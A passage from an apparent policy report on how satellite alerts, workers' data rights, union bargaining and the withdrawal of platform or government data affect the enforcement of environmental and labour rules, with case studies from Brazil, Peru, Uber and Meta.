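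In a satellite image, a shadow or a dried-out swamp can look like a clearing. Real clearings are rare, so most alerts may be false, as with the software that looks for insider traders. A patrol that walks for two days to check an alert and finds untouched forest may ignore the next one. Waiting for a second clear image removes many errors, but it would double the average delay to 64 days, and the loggers may have left by then.

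Methane, the main component of natural gas, is invisible but absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. Software looks for plume-shaped areas where reflected sunlight is missing those wavelengths, then uses the wind speed to estimate the size of the leak. A study in *Nature* found that satellites detected leaks with 92–100% accuracy on clear days, according to Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026) in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*. The nonprofit Carbon Mapper (2026) says it can trace leaks as small as 100 kilograms an hour to their source.

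### Alerts followed by enforcement in Brazil

DETER's speed mattered because Brazilian officers can impose the harshest penalties only on people they catch in the act. Many offenders never pay their fines, but officers can seize or destroy a tractor that is still at the clearing.

The effect of sending officers to stop deforestation is hard to measure because they go where the clearing is worst, so a simple comparison would make them look useless. Assunção and colleagues got around this by using cloud cover. DETER, Brazil's satellite alert system, issued no alerts for areas under cloud, so officers were less likely to go there, whatever was happening on the ground. The study followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and adjusted for rainfall, temperature and crop prices. When cloud covered an extra 10 percentage points of a municipality, Ibama, the federal environmental agency, issued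 about 5.6% fewer fines there, and more forest disappeared the following year. Assunção and colleagues estimate that increasing enforcement by half reduces deforestation by about 25%.

The link between cloud cover and clearing was mostly absent before DETER, which makes it less likely that cloudy years encourage clearing for some other reason. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since the study's margin of error around the 25% estimate runs from about 2% to almost 50%. Assunção and colleagues also calculate that people would have cleared 279,000 square kilometres between 2007 and 2016, rather than the actual 69,500, if enforcement had stayed as it was before DETER. That figure is a long extrapolation from the effect of small increases in cloud cover.

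Later events suggest that enforcement officers mattered at least as much as the satellites. The alerts continued after Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, but his government weakened enforcement, and annual forest clearing rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. It fell to about 6,300 by 2024, after his successor restored enforcement. The satellite images were no worse in 2021 than in 2018, though other things changed over these years, including the price of beef.

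### Alerts for anyone who subscribes

GLAD's deforestation alerts are free, and most people who receive them have no power to destroy the tractors used to clear forest. In *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues studied a random sample of one-kilometre squares of forest in 22 tropical countries between 2011 and 2018. They asked whether deforestation changed when the alerts became available, and whether it changed when an organisation subscribed to alerts for an area.

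Making satellite alerts about forest loss available had no detectable effect on its own. In Africa, however, a square of land was 18% less likely to lose forest once someone had subscribed to alerts for it. The University of Maryland estimates that this saved about 495 square kilometres of forest a year. Subscriptions had no reliable effect in South America or Asia.

Moffette told Hamilton that the alerts probably added more in Africa, because countries such as Indonesia and Peru already had monitoring systems. Colombia and Venezuela, which made up much of the South American sample, also had serious political unrest. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and the study was not designed to test them.

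Organisations also choose when and where to subscribe. A park that has just hired 20 rangers may subscribe because it now has staff to respond to alerts, and the rangers might have protected the forest without them. The 18% therefore combines the effect of the alerts with the effects of whatever else the subscribers were doing.

### Alerts for Indigenous communities in Peru

Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) avoided this problem by running a randomised trial with 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, reported in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*. Federation leaders drew lots in public to choose 39 communities for the programme. Each chosen community picked three monitors, who received training, a smartphone map and monthly alerts, and were paid to patrol once a month. The community then decided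 whether to confront the people clearing its forest or call the authorities.

Communities in the programme lost an average of 8.4 hectares less forest than the others in the first year and 3.3 hectares less in the second. The Rainforest Foundation, whose US branch designed and ran the programme, announced these differences as reductions of 52% and 21%. But the margin of error in the first year runs from 19.4 hectares saved to 2.6 hectares lost, and in the second year it is wider relative to the effect. The programme probably helped, especially where the threat was greatest, but the trial was too small to be sure.

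The second-year result may understate the programme's effect. During that year the Peruvian government ran a campaign against coca growing, which seems to have reduced deforestation in some of the communities without monitors.

The researchers ran the Peruvian trial alongside five others that tested community monitoring of shared resources elsewhere. The six trials together show a smaller but statistically clear reduction in overuse. This is better evidence for paying local monitors than for satellites. The Peruvian trial can't separate the effects of the two, because every community in the programme got the alerts, training and pay together.

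The monitors got better at their work, and their reports of deforestation doubled during the first year although they walked no further. But other residents became less willing to contribute to patrols, apparently because they now saw patrolling as the monitors' job. Paying three people is a sensible way to address free riding, but if the money ran out, a community might patrol less than it did before the payments began.

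### Methane alerts that most recipients ignore

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the International Methane Emissions Observatory, which uses satellite data and AI to find large methane plumes worldwide and alert the governments and companies responsible. UNEP cannot punish anyone who ignores an alert. Its *Invisible but not unseen* gave the response rate in 2024. The later figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025) and WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026).

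| Date | Alerts sent so far | Share that got a response |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 1,200 | Just over 1% |
| October 2025 | More than 3,500 | 12% |
| July 2026 | More than 5,000 | 13% |

The jump to 12% was a real improvement, but the response rate has barely moved since. UNEP wants countries to respond to 80% of major alerts by 2030, and ten countries had reached that level by July 2026. If the 80% target and the overall response rate of 13% cover the same alerts, those ten countries received at most about a sixth of them. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that 13 countries had reached the target by November, including Iraq, Libya and Canada.

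A response to an alert may only be a message that the company is investigating. UNEP had confirmed action on 46 sources by November 2026. One leak can set off many alerts, so 46 is a larger share of the leaks than of the alerts. But UNEP has no comparison group, and companies would have repaired some of the leaks without the alerts.

The repairs still matter because the leaks were very large. UNEP says the five most recent cases involved 125,000 tonnes of methane, with the same effect on the climate as nearly 2.5 million cars in a year. It equates all 46 cases to 26 million cars, which at the same rate is about 1.3 million tonnes of methane. That is roughly 1% of the around 120 million tonnes that the International Energy Agency estimates fossil fuel production and use release each year.

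UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, said, "Inaction is not an oversight – it is a choice." That choice is easy where ignoring an alert carries no penalty. Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to companies in 13 US states in 2026 and heard back from about half. Its chief executive, Riley Duren, told Colman and colleagues that states differ in how they reward or punish companies, and that many lack staff. Half is far better than 13%, but the notices went to different companies under different laws, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the threat of a penalty.

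That threat is now weakening. In October 2026, President Trump announced at a rally in Texas that he was ending his predecessor's methane rules, days after a satellite had detected a large plume from oil and gas wells in the state. The Environmental Protection Agency was also about to remove penalties for the largest leaks.

### Boats and farms missing from official records

Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit, uses satellites to find fishing boats that don't reveal where they are. Many ships broadcast their position by radio, but a crew can switch the transmitter off, and some countries do not require fishing boats to carry one. In a 2024 study, researchers at the organisation trained software to find vessels in radar images, then checked which of them were also broadcasting. About three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. These vessels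 were not necessarily fishing illegally, but the radar detections would help a coastguard with only one patrol boat decide where to send it.

Cassandra Handan-Nader and Daniel Ho of Stanford University used a similar method on land. North Carolina has thousands of large poultry farms, whose manure can pollute rivers, and the state does not require most of them to register with its environmental regulator. Two environmental groups had mapped the farms by eye from aerial photographs. In 2019 Handan-Nader and Ho trained an image-recognition model on that map, and it found 15% more farms than the groups had. They estimated that a regulator could use the model to find 95% of the farms with less than a tenth of the labour of a manual search.

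This is a large gain in capability for a small organisation. Neither study measured whether anyone fished or polluted less afterwards.

Governments can use the same technology to monitor their citizens. In 2022 the French tax authority reported that software searching aerial photographs had found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, which brought in about €10 million in extra tax. The search was legitimate, since the owners had broken the rules. But the tax authority could bill the owners itself, whereas a charity that finds an unregistered farm has to persuade someone else to inspect it.

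### How violators adapt

The original DETER could reliably detect only clearings of about 25 hectares (four pixels) or more. A rancher who wanted 100 hectares could clear ten separate plots of 10 hectares and hope that none set off an alert. After DETER began, small clearings made up a growing share of Amazon deforestation. Some ranchers may have been evading the satellite, but the share may also have grown because officers stopped the big clearings while small farmers carried on as before.

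This evasion does not account for the main Brazilian result, because Assunção and colleagues measured deforestation with a separate annual survey. Its images had pixels of 20–30 metres, so most of the rancher's ten plots would still have counted. The survey did not count forest that people had thinned but not completely cleared. Leal Filho, Alves and colleagues (2026) find in *Beyond the reporting of disturbed areas* that such damage is becoming more important in Brazil. INPE, the space agency that runs DETER, has since switched to sharper images, and the newer system also records forest degradation.

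Violators can also move elsewhere. The Peruvian trial found no sign that clearing shifted to nearby land, though its estimates were again imprecise. One reason clearing may not have shifted is that people there travel mostly by boat and the communities occupy much of the riverbank. An earlier version of Assunção and colleagues' study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, likewise reported that displacement to neighbouring areas did not drive its results.

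Polluters can also avoid detection by timing their emissions. Some official air monitors in the United States take a reading only once every six days, on a public schedule. In a 2021 study, the economist Eric Zou used satellite data and found that the air was dirtier on the days in between. Methane satellites mostly need sunlight, so a gas company that has to empty a pipeline could do it at night.

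### Who has to act on an alert

The best evidence that alerts reduce harm comes from places where an authority could punish people quickly. The African results are consistent with this, since the reduction was larger in protected areas and concessions, where a park service or a company was already responsible for the forest. A local group may get a similar result by alerting the police, as some Peruvian communities tried to do, but it then depends on the police coming.

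Rights over land probably help too, although nobody has tested this directly. A community with legal title can tell an intruder to leave and has a stronger claim to police protection. Of the 76 communities in the Peruvian trial, 60 had title and the others were seeking it, but the trial did not compare the two groups. Title also doesn't make it any safer to confront armed coca growers. Staff could not safely reach two of the communities that had won places in the programme.

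Buyers can sometimes enforce environmental limits when the state will not. In 2006 the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared Amazon land, and satellite images let them check whether farmers complied. Before the agreement, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the region replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. Farmers who expected to sell to those traders had a strong reason to comply, even if they never met an officer from Ibama, the federal environmental agency. The agreement also depended on competition law allowing it, and in 2025 Brazil's competition authority opened a case against the traders as a suspected cartel.

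The European Union had planned something similar for gas, with reporting rules that would later help it restrict imports from the most polluting fields. In October 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone the rules for three years. Fossil fuel companies had campaigned for a delay, citing the energy crisis that followed the war in Iran. Even good satellite images give a buyer little leverage over a seller when the buyer badly needs the gas.

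### Harms that satellites cannot record

Aerial images can reveal some of the harm done by companies that build AI. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial thermal images that appeared to show 33 gas turbines running without a permit at xAI's data centre in Memphis. The county later gave the company a permit for 15 turbines.

Most of the harms in the gradual disempowerment argument leave no trace that a satellite could photograph. If an employer's software removes half an hour from each worker's timesheet every day, the evidence is in the payroll system. If a bank's model unfairly refuses loans to people from certain districts, outsiders see only separate refusals, each of which might have a good explanation. A satellite measures every forest the same way, and the logger can't edit the image. A regulator that wanted equally reliable evidence about loans would need a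 legal right to inspect the bank's records, and would still have to trust the bank to keep them honestly.

The results about alerts probably carry over better than the results about detection, since a union with perfect data on underpayment would still need a court, a labour inspector or a strike to recover the money. The forest and methane studies likely overstate what AI monitoring can do about hidden harms, because those are harder to detect.

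## Court rulings and pay data in the disputes of gig workers and unions

European law gives workers a way to obtain some of the evidence that companies hold. An Uber driver in London can't see in the app what a passenger paid for a particular trip, but Uber has a record of it, and data protection law lets the driver ask for a copy.

Uber's software does much of a manager's work. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work, set pay, rate workers or dismiss them. The Dutch union FNV (2021) published an English version of a judgment that describes how Uber's system worked at the time. The software used the location and direction of nearby drivers to decide who would be offered a ride, and the first to accept got it. Uber kept 25% of the fare, decided fare disputes and ranked drivers as Gold, Platinum or Diamond.

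The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and remains part of British law, lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. With some exceptions, it also bans letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect a person. Where the exceptions apply, the person can usually ask for a human to review the decision and for a meaningful explanation of how the software reached it.

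### What Uber and Ola drivers won in court

James Farrar, a former Uber driver, founded Worker Info Exchange to help drivers use these rights. The group and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported drivers from Britain and Portugal who sued Uber and its rival Ola in Amsterdam.

The first rulings, in March 2021, were mixed. The court ordered Uber to hand over data it had used to suspend two drivers for alleged fraud. But the court did not accept that software alone had suspended them, and it awarded no damages (Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands*). In Ola's case, it did class deductions from a driver's earnings as automated decisions (ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*). Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports the campaigners' complaint that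 drivers had to prove a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation. A driver who knows only that the app has stopped working would struggle to prove that.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went much further, finding that Uber's human reviews of dismissals were only "a symbolic act" and that trade secrets did not excuse the company from explaining its decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had to tell the dismissed drivers which factors its software had considered and how it had weighted them.

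Uber responded mostly with more information about the human reviews. In October 2023 a judge ruled that this did not comply with the order for two of the drivers. Uber had explained a third dismissal adequately, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. By then Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, and the amount was growing by €4,000 a day. The judge suspected that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model (ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

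It is unclear whether the drivers ever received the money. It was a large sum for two people, but Uber's revenue that year was more than $100 million a day, so it could easily afford €4,000 a day to keep its methods secret. The order was also for an explanation, and did not restore the drivers' accounts or replace their lost income.

The campaign did change how a public authority treats drivers. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* credits it with persuading Transport for London, which licenses the city's drivers, to stop automatically revoking licences when a face or location check suggested that someone had shared an account. The fund has an interest in this claim because it paid for some of the litigation, but drivers accused of sharing accounts now get a hearing of some kind.

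### A fine too large to ignore

In 2020 a human rights group complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 French Uber drivers. The authority passed the investigation to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. In August 2026 it fined Uber a further €824,990,000 for suspending and dismissing drivers by software, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

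The last fine is about 1,400 times the penalty in the court case. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber also denies that software ever dismissed anyone permanently without human review. Many more drivers lost access temporarily on suspicion of fraud, but Uber says most of those suspensions were brief.

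The fine gives Uber a reason to change its procedures, but it concerns events between 2018 and 2022, and Newman (2026) expects in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* that appeals could take several more years. Fines go to the state, so drivers have to sue separately for compensation. About 19,000 of them are preparing to do so with Brahim Ben Ali, a French driver who lost his account after organising protests in 2019. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* reports his estimate that claims could be worth around €40,000 each. If all 19,000 won that much, Uber would owe them about €760 million.

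### What the drivers' data revealed about their pay

Worker Info Exchange also pooled the data it obtained. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used the pooled data to study what happened after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK in 2023. Before then, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share. Under dynamic pricing, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

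The study covers more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data came in 40 or more separate files. The files did not link fares to payments, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure, and they cared especially about waiting time, which Uber does not pay for. The table shows average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, before costs such as fuel and insurance.

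| Pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |

These figures imply that the paid share of drivers' time fell from about 60% to 53%, and that extra waiting explains roughly four-fifths of the fall in pay for all time worked. The drivers blamed Uber for recruiting too many people. In the bargaining model, a queue of idle drivers improves Uber's outside option and costs Uber almost nothing.

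Uber says that the share of fares it keeps has stayed fairly flat. Binns and colleagues found that the mean share did stay at 25%, but the median driver now lost 29% to Uber, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. Uber took a larger percentage of expensive fares, so the mean can understate its share of the total. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%.

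After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, it kept £11.70 for each hour that drivers spent on trips, up from £8.47 in 2020–2022. Binns and colleagues report this as a 38% increase, apparently without adjusting for inflation. UK prices rose by about a fifth between the two periods, so the real increase was probably closer to 15%.

Of the 114 drivers with continuous records for the year before and the year after the new system began, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model trained on earlier trips failed completely on trips from 2023, so experienced drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned. Models trained on trips under the new system predicted pay well, though, and drivers may also have learned its patterns over time.

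The study can't establish that dynamic pricing caused all this, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides changed too. The sample is a tiny part of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and drivers who sign up with a campaign group may have had worse experiences than most. But the figures on how Uber and its drivers split each fare come from Uber's own records and follow directly from the new system.

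### What changed after the drivers pooled their data

In December 2024, six months before the study appeared, Uber began telling drivers what share of their fares it took on average each week. Pressure from drivers and journalists may have contributed. The company still doesn't reveal its share of each trip, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Dynamic pricing continues, and the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, wants the government to ban it for workers' pay (Partington, 2026, *Trades Union Congress report calls for ban on "dynamic pricing"*).

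The data may prove more useful in court. In September 2026 WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, sued Uber over pay and the allocation of rides on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in the UK and six EU countries. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites provisional estimates by the consultancy Oxera, based on drivers' records. In the British data, 66.7% of drivers lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% lost an average of €7,508. These are a claimant's figures, and they imply that about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose income.

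Uber rejects the allegations and says it does not adjust prices or rides to a driver's past behaviour, although its chief executive once told investors that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based partly on their behaviour. Drivers can't easily settle this from their own records, because they would need to know what Uber offered other drivers nearby, which a court could order the company to disclose.

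The drivers' lawsuit against Uber is possible partly because a commercial funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for it, according to Litigation Finance Insider. This is an old solution to the free-rider problem. No driver has to risk the cost of suing, and in return funders usually take a share of any compensation.

### Groups that pool workers' data

Worker Info Exchange is a worker data collective, an organisation through which workers combine records of their work to strengthen their position. Such groups need far fewer members than a union does. Records from 258 of Uber's British drivers were enough to reveal a pattern in pay, although a strike by that many drivers would cause little disruption.

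In 2023, a union in Colorado campaigned for a law to make companies such as Uber and Lyft more open about pay. The bill failed, and some organisers thought the companies' lobbyists had seemed more credible because they could cite internal data. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built with the union to gather drivers' records. It collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. In 2024, the state passed a similar bill, which requires companies to give drivers information such as the fare and distance before they accept a ride. Organisers said the data had influenced the wording of the law and helped it pass.

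This is one of the better examples of a tool that helped workers gain leverage, though the legislature supplied the power and the organisers were judging their own campaign. Nobody has yet shown that the law raised drivers' pay. A driver who can see that a trip pays badly may still have to take it if refusing means waiting another hour.

Collectives are also expensive to run. Binns and colleagues warn that companies often respond to data requests only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers, and that someone has to store years of sensitive records safely. Worker Info Exchange has relied on foundation grants for this work, so it could run out of money while drivers still need it. A company can also make it hard for a group to operate. People doing small online tasks for Amazon's Mechanical Turk planned joint campaigns on a site called Dynamo. The site had to stop admitting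 new members after Amazon closed the account it used to check that they were real workers.

### Employee status and the right to bargain

Even perfect pay records do not entitle a driver to a higher rate. Employment law can give her that right, because employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and often to the terms of a collective agreement.

Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in a case Farrar had brought, that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The courts counted time spent waiting for a ride as working time. Uber still pays only from the moment a driver accepts a ride, and in most months since 2023 the drivers in Binns and colleagues' sample have spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

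In the Netherlands, FNV persuaded a court in 2021 that Uber drivers were employees. The court's reasons included algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of passengers' ratings, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status*. The ruling would have brought the drivers under the collective agreement for taxis, but in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for the drivers in the case. It noted that they had bought their own cars, chose their hours, could refuse rides and bore financial risks, and that many also worked for other platforms (Eurofound, *Uber ruling*, 2026). Some of Uber's drivers had joined the case on the company's side.

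The court left open whether other drivers might be employees, depending on their circumstances. That is fair to drivers who really do run their own businesses, but it slows organising because a union can't win the same status for everyone in a single case. But the same court classed Temper, a platform for temporary shifts, as an employment agency. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal Temper workers qualify as temporary agency workers*, Temper must therefore follow employment law and, in some periods, the agency workers' collective agreement, though the firm expects an appeal.

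The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives platform workers rights concerning both their data and their employment status. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides what counts as control, so Dutch and Spanish drivers could still be classified differently.

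The directive's rules on software also protect the self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone, and platforms must explain how their systems affect pay. Platforms must also provide a private channel for workers to contact one another, which may matter because drivers who never meet can't easily organise. Self-employed drivers can already bargain together in many cases, because European Commission guidelines of 2022 exempt them from competition law. But Uber doesn't have to agree to anything, and the directive doesn't set a rate of pay or apply in the UK.

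### Union chatbots and employers' software

Unions with recognised members have used AI for more routine work. In 2016 OUR Walmart, a group that campaigned for the retailer's employees, released an app with a chatbot built on IBM's Watson. Employees could ask, for example, whether they were entitled to sick leave, and get an answer based on company policy and the law. Walmart told managers to discourage staff from downloading the app, saying the group wanted their personal information. The company evidently thought the app might help the group recruit.

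Language models can do much more than Watson could. A union with 300 contracts could use one to find every clause that allows an employer to monitor staff, compare the wording, and draft a version that protects staff better. This would save days of work. But most accounts of such uses come from unions and software suppliers, and there is little independent evidence that the models have led to better contracts.

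Employers can learn more than unions because they run the workplace. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, a grocery chain owned by Amazon, was scoring its stores by how likely they were to unionise, using measures such as racial diversity and the distance to the nearest union office. A union would find such a list very useful, but only the company had the data to make it.

Amazon had another advantage when workers at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, voted against a union in 2021. According to Teke Wiggin's 2025 study, the company could send its arguments through the app and devices that workers needed for their jobs. Workers also told Wiggin that Amazon relaxed its software's demands during the campaign, which gave them less reason to want a union. It is impossible to say how many votes this changed. A chatbot would not have let the union send messages through those devices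 or relax the software's demands.

The law could limit such methods. In 2022 the chief lawyer of the US labour board proposed treating intrusive monitoring as illegal if it would discourage workers from organising. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

### Terms on AI that strikers won

The strongest protections have come from workers who could stop production. About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, a studio can't require writers to use AI, must tell them when it gives them AI-generated material, and can't treat AI-generated text as source material to pay them less. The writers won these terms by picketing and going without income while studios still depended on them for scripts.

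The contract could not make studios order more programmes, and rules about how an employer may use AI protect only the people it still hires. The writers' union later counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. The strike itself and cuts by streaming companies explain much of the fall, and AI probably explains little of it.

Video game performers won a contract term that directly protects strikes, after a strike that began in July 2024 and lasted almost a year. The new contract requires game companies to get an actor's consent to digitally copy their voice, and it lets actors suspend that consent during a strike. Without this rule, a company could have recorded an actor in May, then used a copy of her voice to finish the game while she was on strike in June. The rule does not stop companies from using synthetic voices that don't resemble any particular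 person, so it will protect strikes less as those voices improve.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts had even more leverage, because goods can't easily reach those regions by another route. They went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years, then threatened to strike again over automation. Their January 2025 contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, though ports can introduce some new machinery if they protect jobs. Employers who could run terminals without dockworkers would have had less reason to sign, so the ban also protects the union's leverage in the next negotiations.

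### Whether the threat of automation holds down wages

An employer can use automation in bargaining without installing it. Suppose a warehouse pays its staff $25 an hour and could replace them with machines at a cost equivalent to $27. The machines are not worth buying at current wages, but they still limit the raise the union can win, because at $28 an hour the staff would cost more than the machines.

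The economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu (2024) built the threat of automation into a model of the American labour market. Wages usually rise in a boom because firms struggle to find staff. In the model, firms that can't fill a job can automate it instead, so workers gain less from the shortage. This helps explain why wages sometimes grow slowly when unemployment is low. But Leduc and Liu assume that the threat affects bargaining, so the model's fit with the data is only indirect evidence of that effect.

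Antoine Arnoud (2018) compared occupations instead and found that wages grew more slowly in those that machines could more easily take over. This evidence is more direct, though wages in these occupations may also have grown slowly because firms did automate some of the work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. This figure combines the effect of lost jobs with any effect on bargaining.

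A good test would need employers that suddenly gained a credible way to automate but had not yet used it. Uber may soon be such an employer. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* reports that the company plans to introduce driverless cars in cities from London to Zagreb, at first with human supervisors. If enough drivers keep requesting their data, researchers could compare drivers' pay in those cities with pay in similar ones before the cars take many trips.

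## Cases in which access to data or models was withdrawn

Uber's drivers could demand records about themselves, but a researcher who studies political advertising or a charity that maps pollution needs data about other people and places, and often gets it only because a company or government agency chooses to share it. Their tools may also run on another company's AI model and on rented computers. If the body they are watching, or one of its allies, controls the data, the model or the computers, they can use these tools only as long as that body allows it.

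### Social media data

Researchers at New York University asked Facebook users to install Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that recorded which political advertisements they saw and how advertisers had targeted them. The researchers said Facebook did not publish equivalent information, according to The Verge's *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (2021). In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Edelson and McCoy (2021), in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next*, say they had to suspend investigations into Facebook's role in vaccine misinformation, distrust of elections and the violence at the US Capitol on 6 January. Edelson told Flux (2021) that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost data they got through the project.

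The plug-in kept working, but according to The Markup, the researchers lost access to Facebook's public research tools, whose data they had been combining with the data volunteers sent them. Facebook could not cut off the volunteers as easily, because they were its customers.

Facebook said it acted to protect privacy. Writing for the company in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) said the project collected data by unauthorised means and mentioned Facebook's obligations under a Federal Trade Commission order. The explanation was weak. Mozilla, which had audited the project's privacy practices, rejected it, and the commission told Facebook that the order allowed for good-faith research. Edelson also pointed out that the ban came hours after her team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about 6 January. But the two sides had been arguing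 for months, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

Three years later, on 14 August 2024, Meta (formerly Facebook) closed CrowdTangle, a much more widely used tool that let newsrooms and researchers see in near real time which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta did so 12 weeks before the US presidential election, despite the protests described in Ortutay (2024), *Meta kills off misinformation tracking tool CrowdTangle despite pleas from researchers, journalists*. Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* says the tool had for four years exasperated the executives responsible for it. When a monitoring tool has some effect, the company that controls it has a reason to close it.

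Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which Platformer judges better in some important ways. However, OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reports that applicants must belong to a qualified academic or nonprofit institution, which excludes most commercial newsrooms. An investigation by three research and journalism groups, published in Columbia Journalism Review, found that the library had fewer features than CrowdTangle and that getting access was slow. Nobody outside Meta could rebuild CrowdTangle, because the posts are on Meta's servers.

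Until 2023, academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month from Twitter, now X, for free. They could also cheaply buy a live sample of 10% of all tweets, or roughly a billion a month. The company then introduced subscriptions costing $42,000 to $210,000 a month. By Nieman Lab's figures, the most expensive subscription supplied 80% fewer tweets than the old sample at about 400 times the price, or about 2,000 times the price per tweet.

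Before the change, researchers listed more than 250 projects that it would put at risk. The Japan Times (2023) reported that by November 2023 researchers had cancelled, suspended or altered more than 100 studies and were struggling to trace false reports about the war in Gaza. In a survey of 168 research groups, summarised on snurb.info, about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform, though the groups that had lost the most may have been the most likely to answer. The surveyed groups had also built software and public datasets that they could no longer maintain.

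Over half of the researchers in that survey also dropped projects for fear that X would sue them. The fear was reasonable, since X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on the platform. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but a university department might not want to spend a year in court even if it would win. X's new prices applied to everyone and may have been meant mainly to raise money, but they also stopped research.

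### Environmental data from the US government

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a mapping tool called EJScreen in 2015. It combined pollution data with census figures on poverty and race, so residents could check whether their neighbourhood had more than its share of dirty air. Waste Dive reports that some regulators consulted it when deciding on permits, and that a team at Johns Hopkins University used it to choose where to measure air pollution. The EPA took it offline in February 2025, soon after President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity and equity programmes. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Removed EJ Screen from Its Website* reports that two other EPA tools, which had used EJScreen's demographic data, lost some functions.

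Volunteers soon put a working copy of EJScreen online, though at first it had fewer functions than the original. They could do this because, as The Daily Climate's *Volunteers scramble to rescue federal environmental data* notes, much of the underlying data was still on government websites, and anyone may copy it. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group that archives such data, reports that by August 2025 the government had removed at least 16 tools related to the environment, health and equity. The group told WBUR (2025) that it had collected the data for 13 of them and preserved five.

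This is a much better recovery than researchers managed at Twitter or Meta, but a copy gets out of date. Environmental Health News' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over shutdown of climate and pollution data* cites experts who warn that losing the tools leaves important data frozen at 2025 levels. If a chemical plant opens in 2027, the volunteers' map will still show the air as it was before, unless somebody keeps measuring the air. AI can help volunteers rewrite the software in a few days, but it can't replace the measurements.

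### Access to AI models

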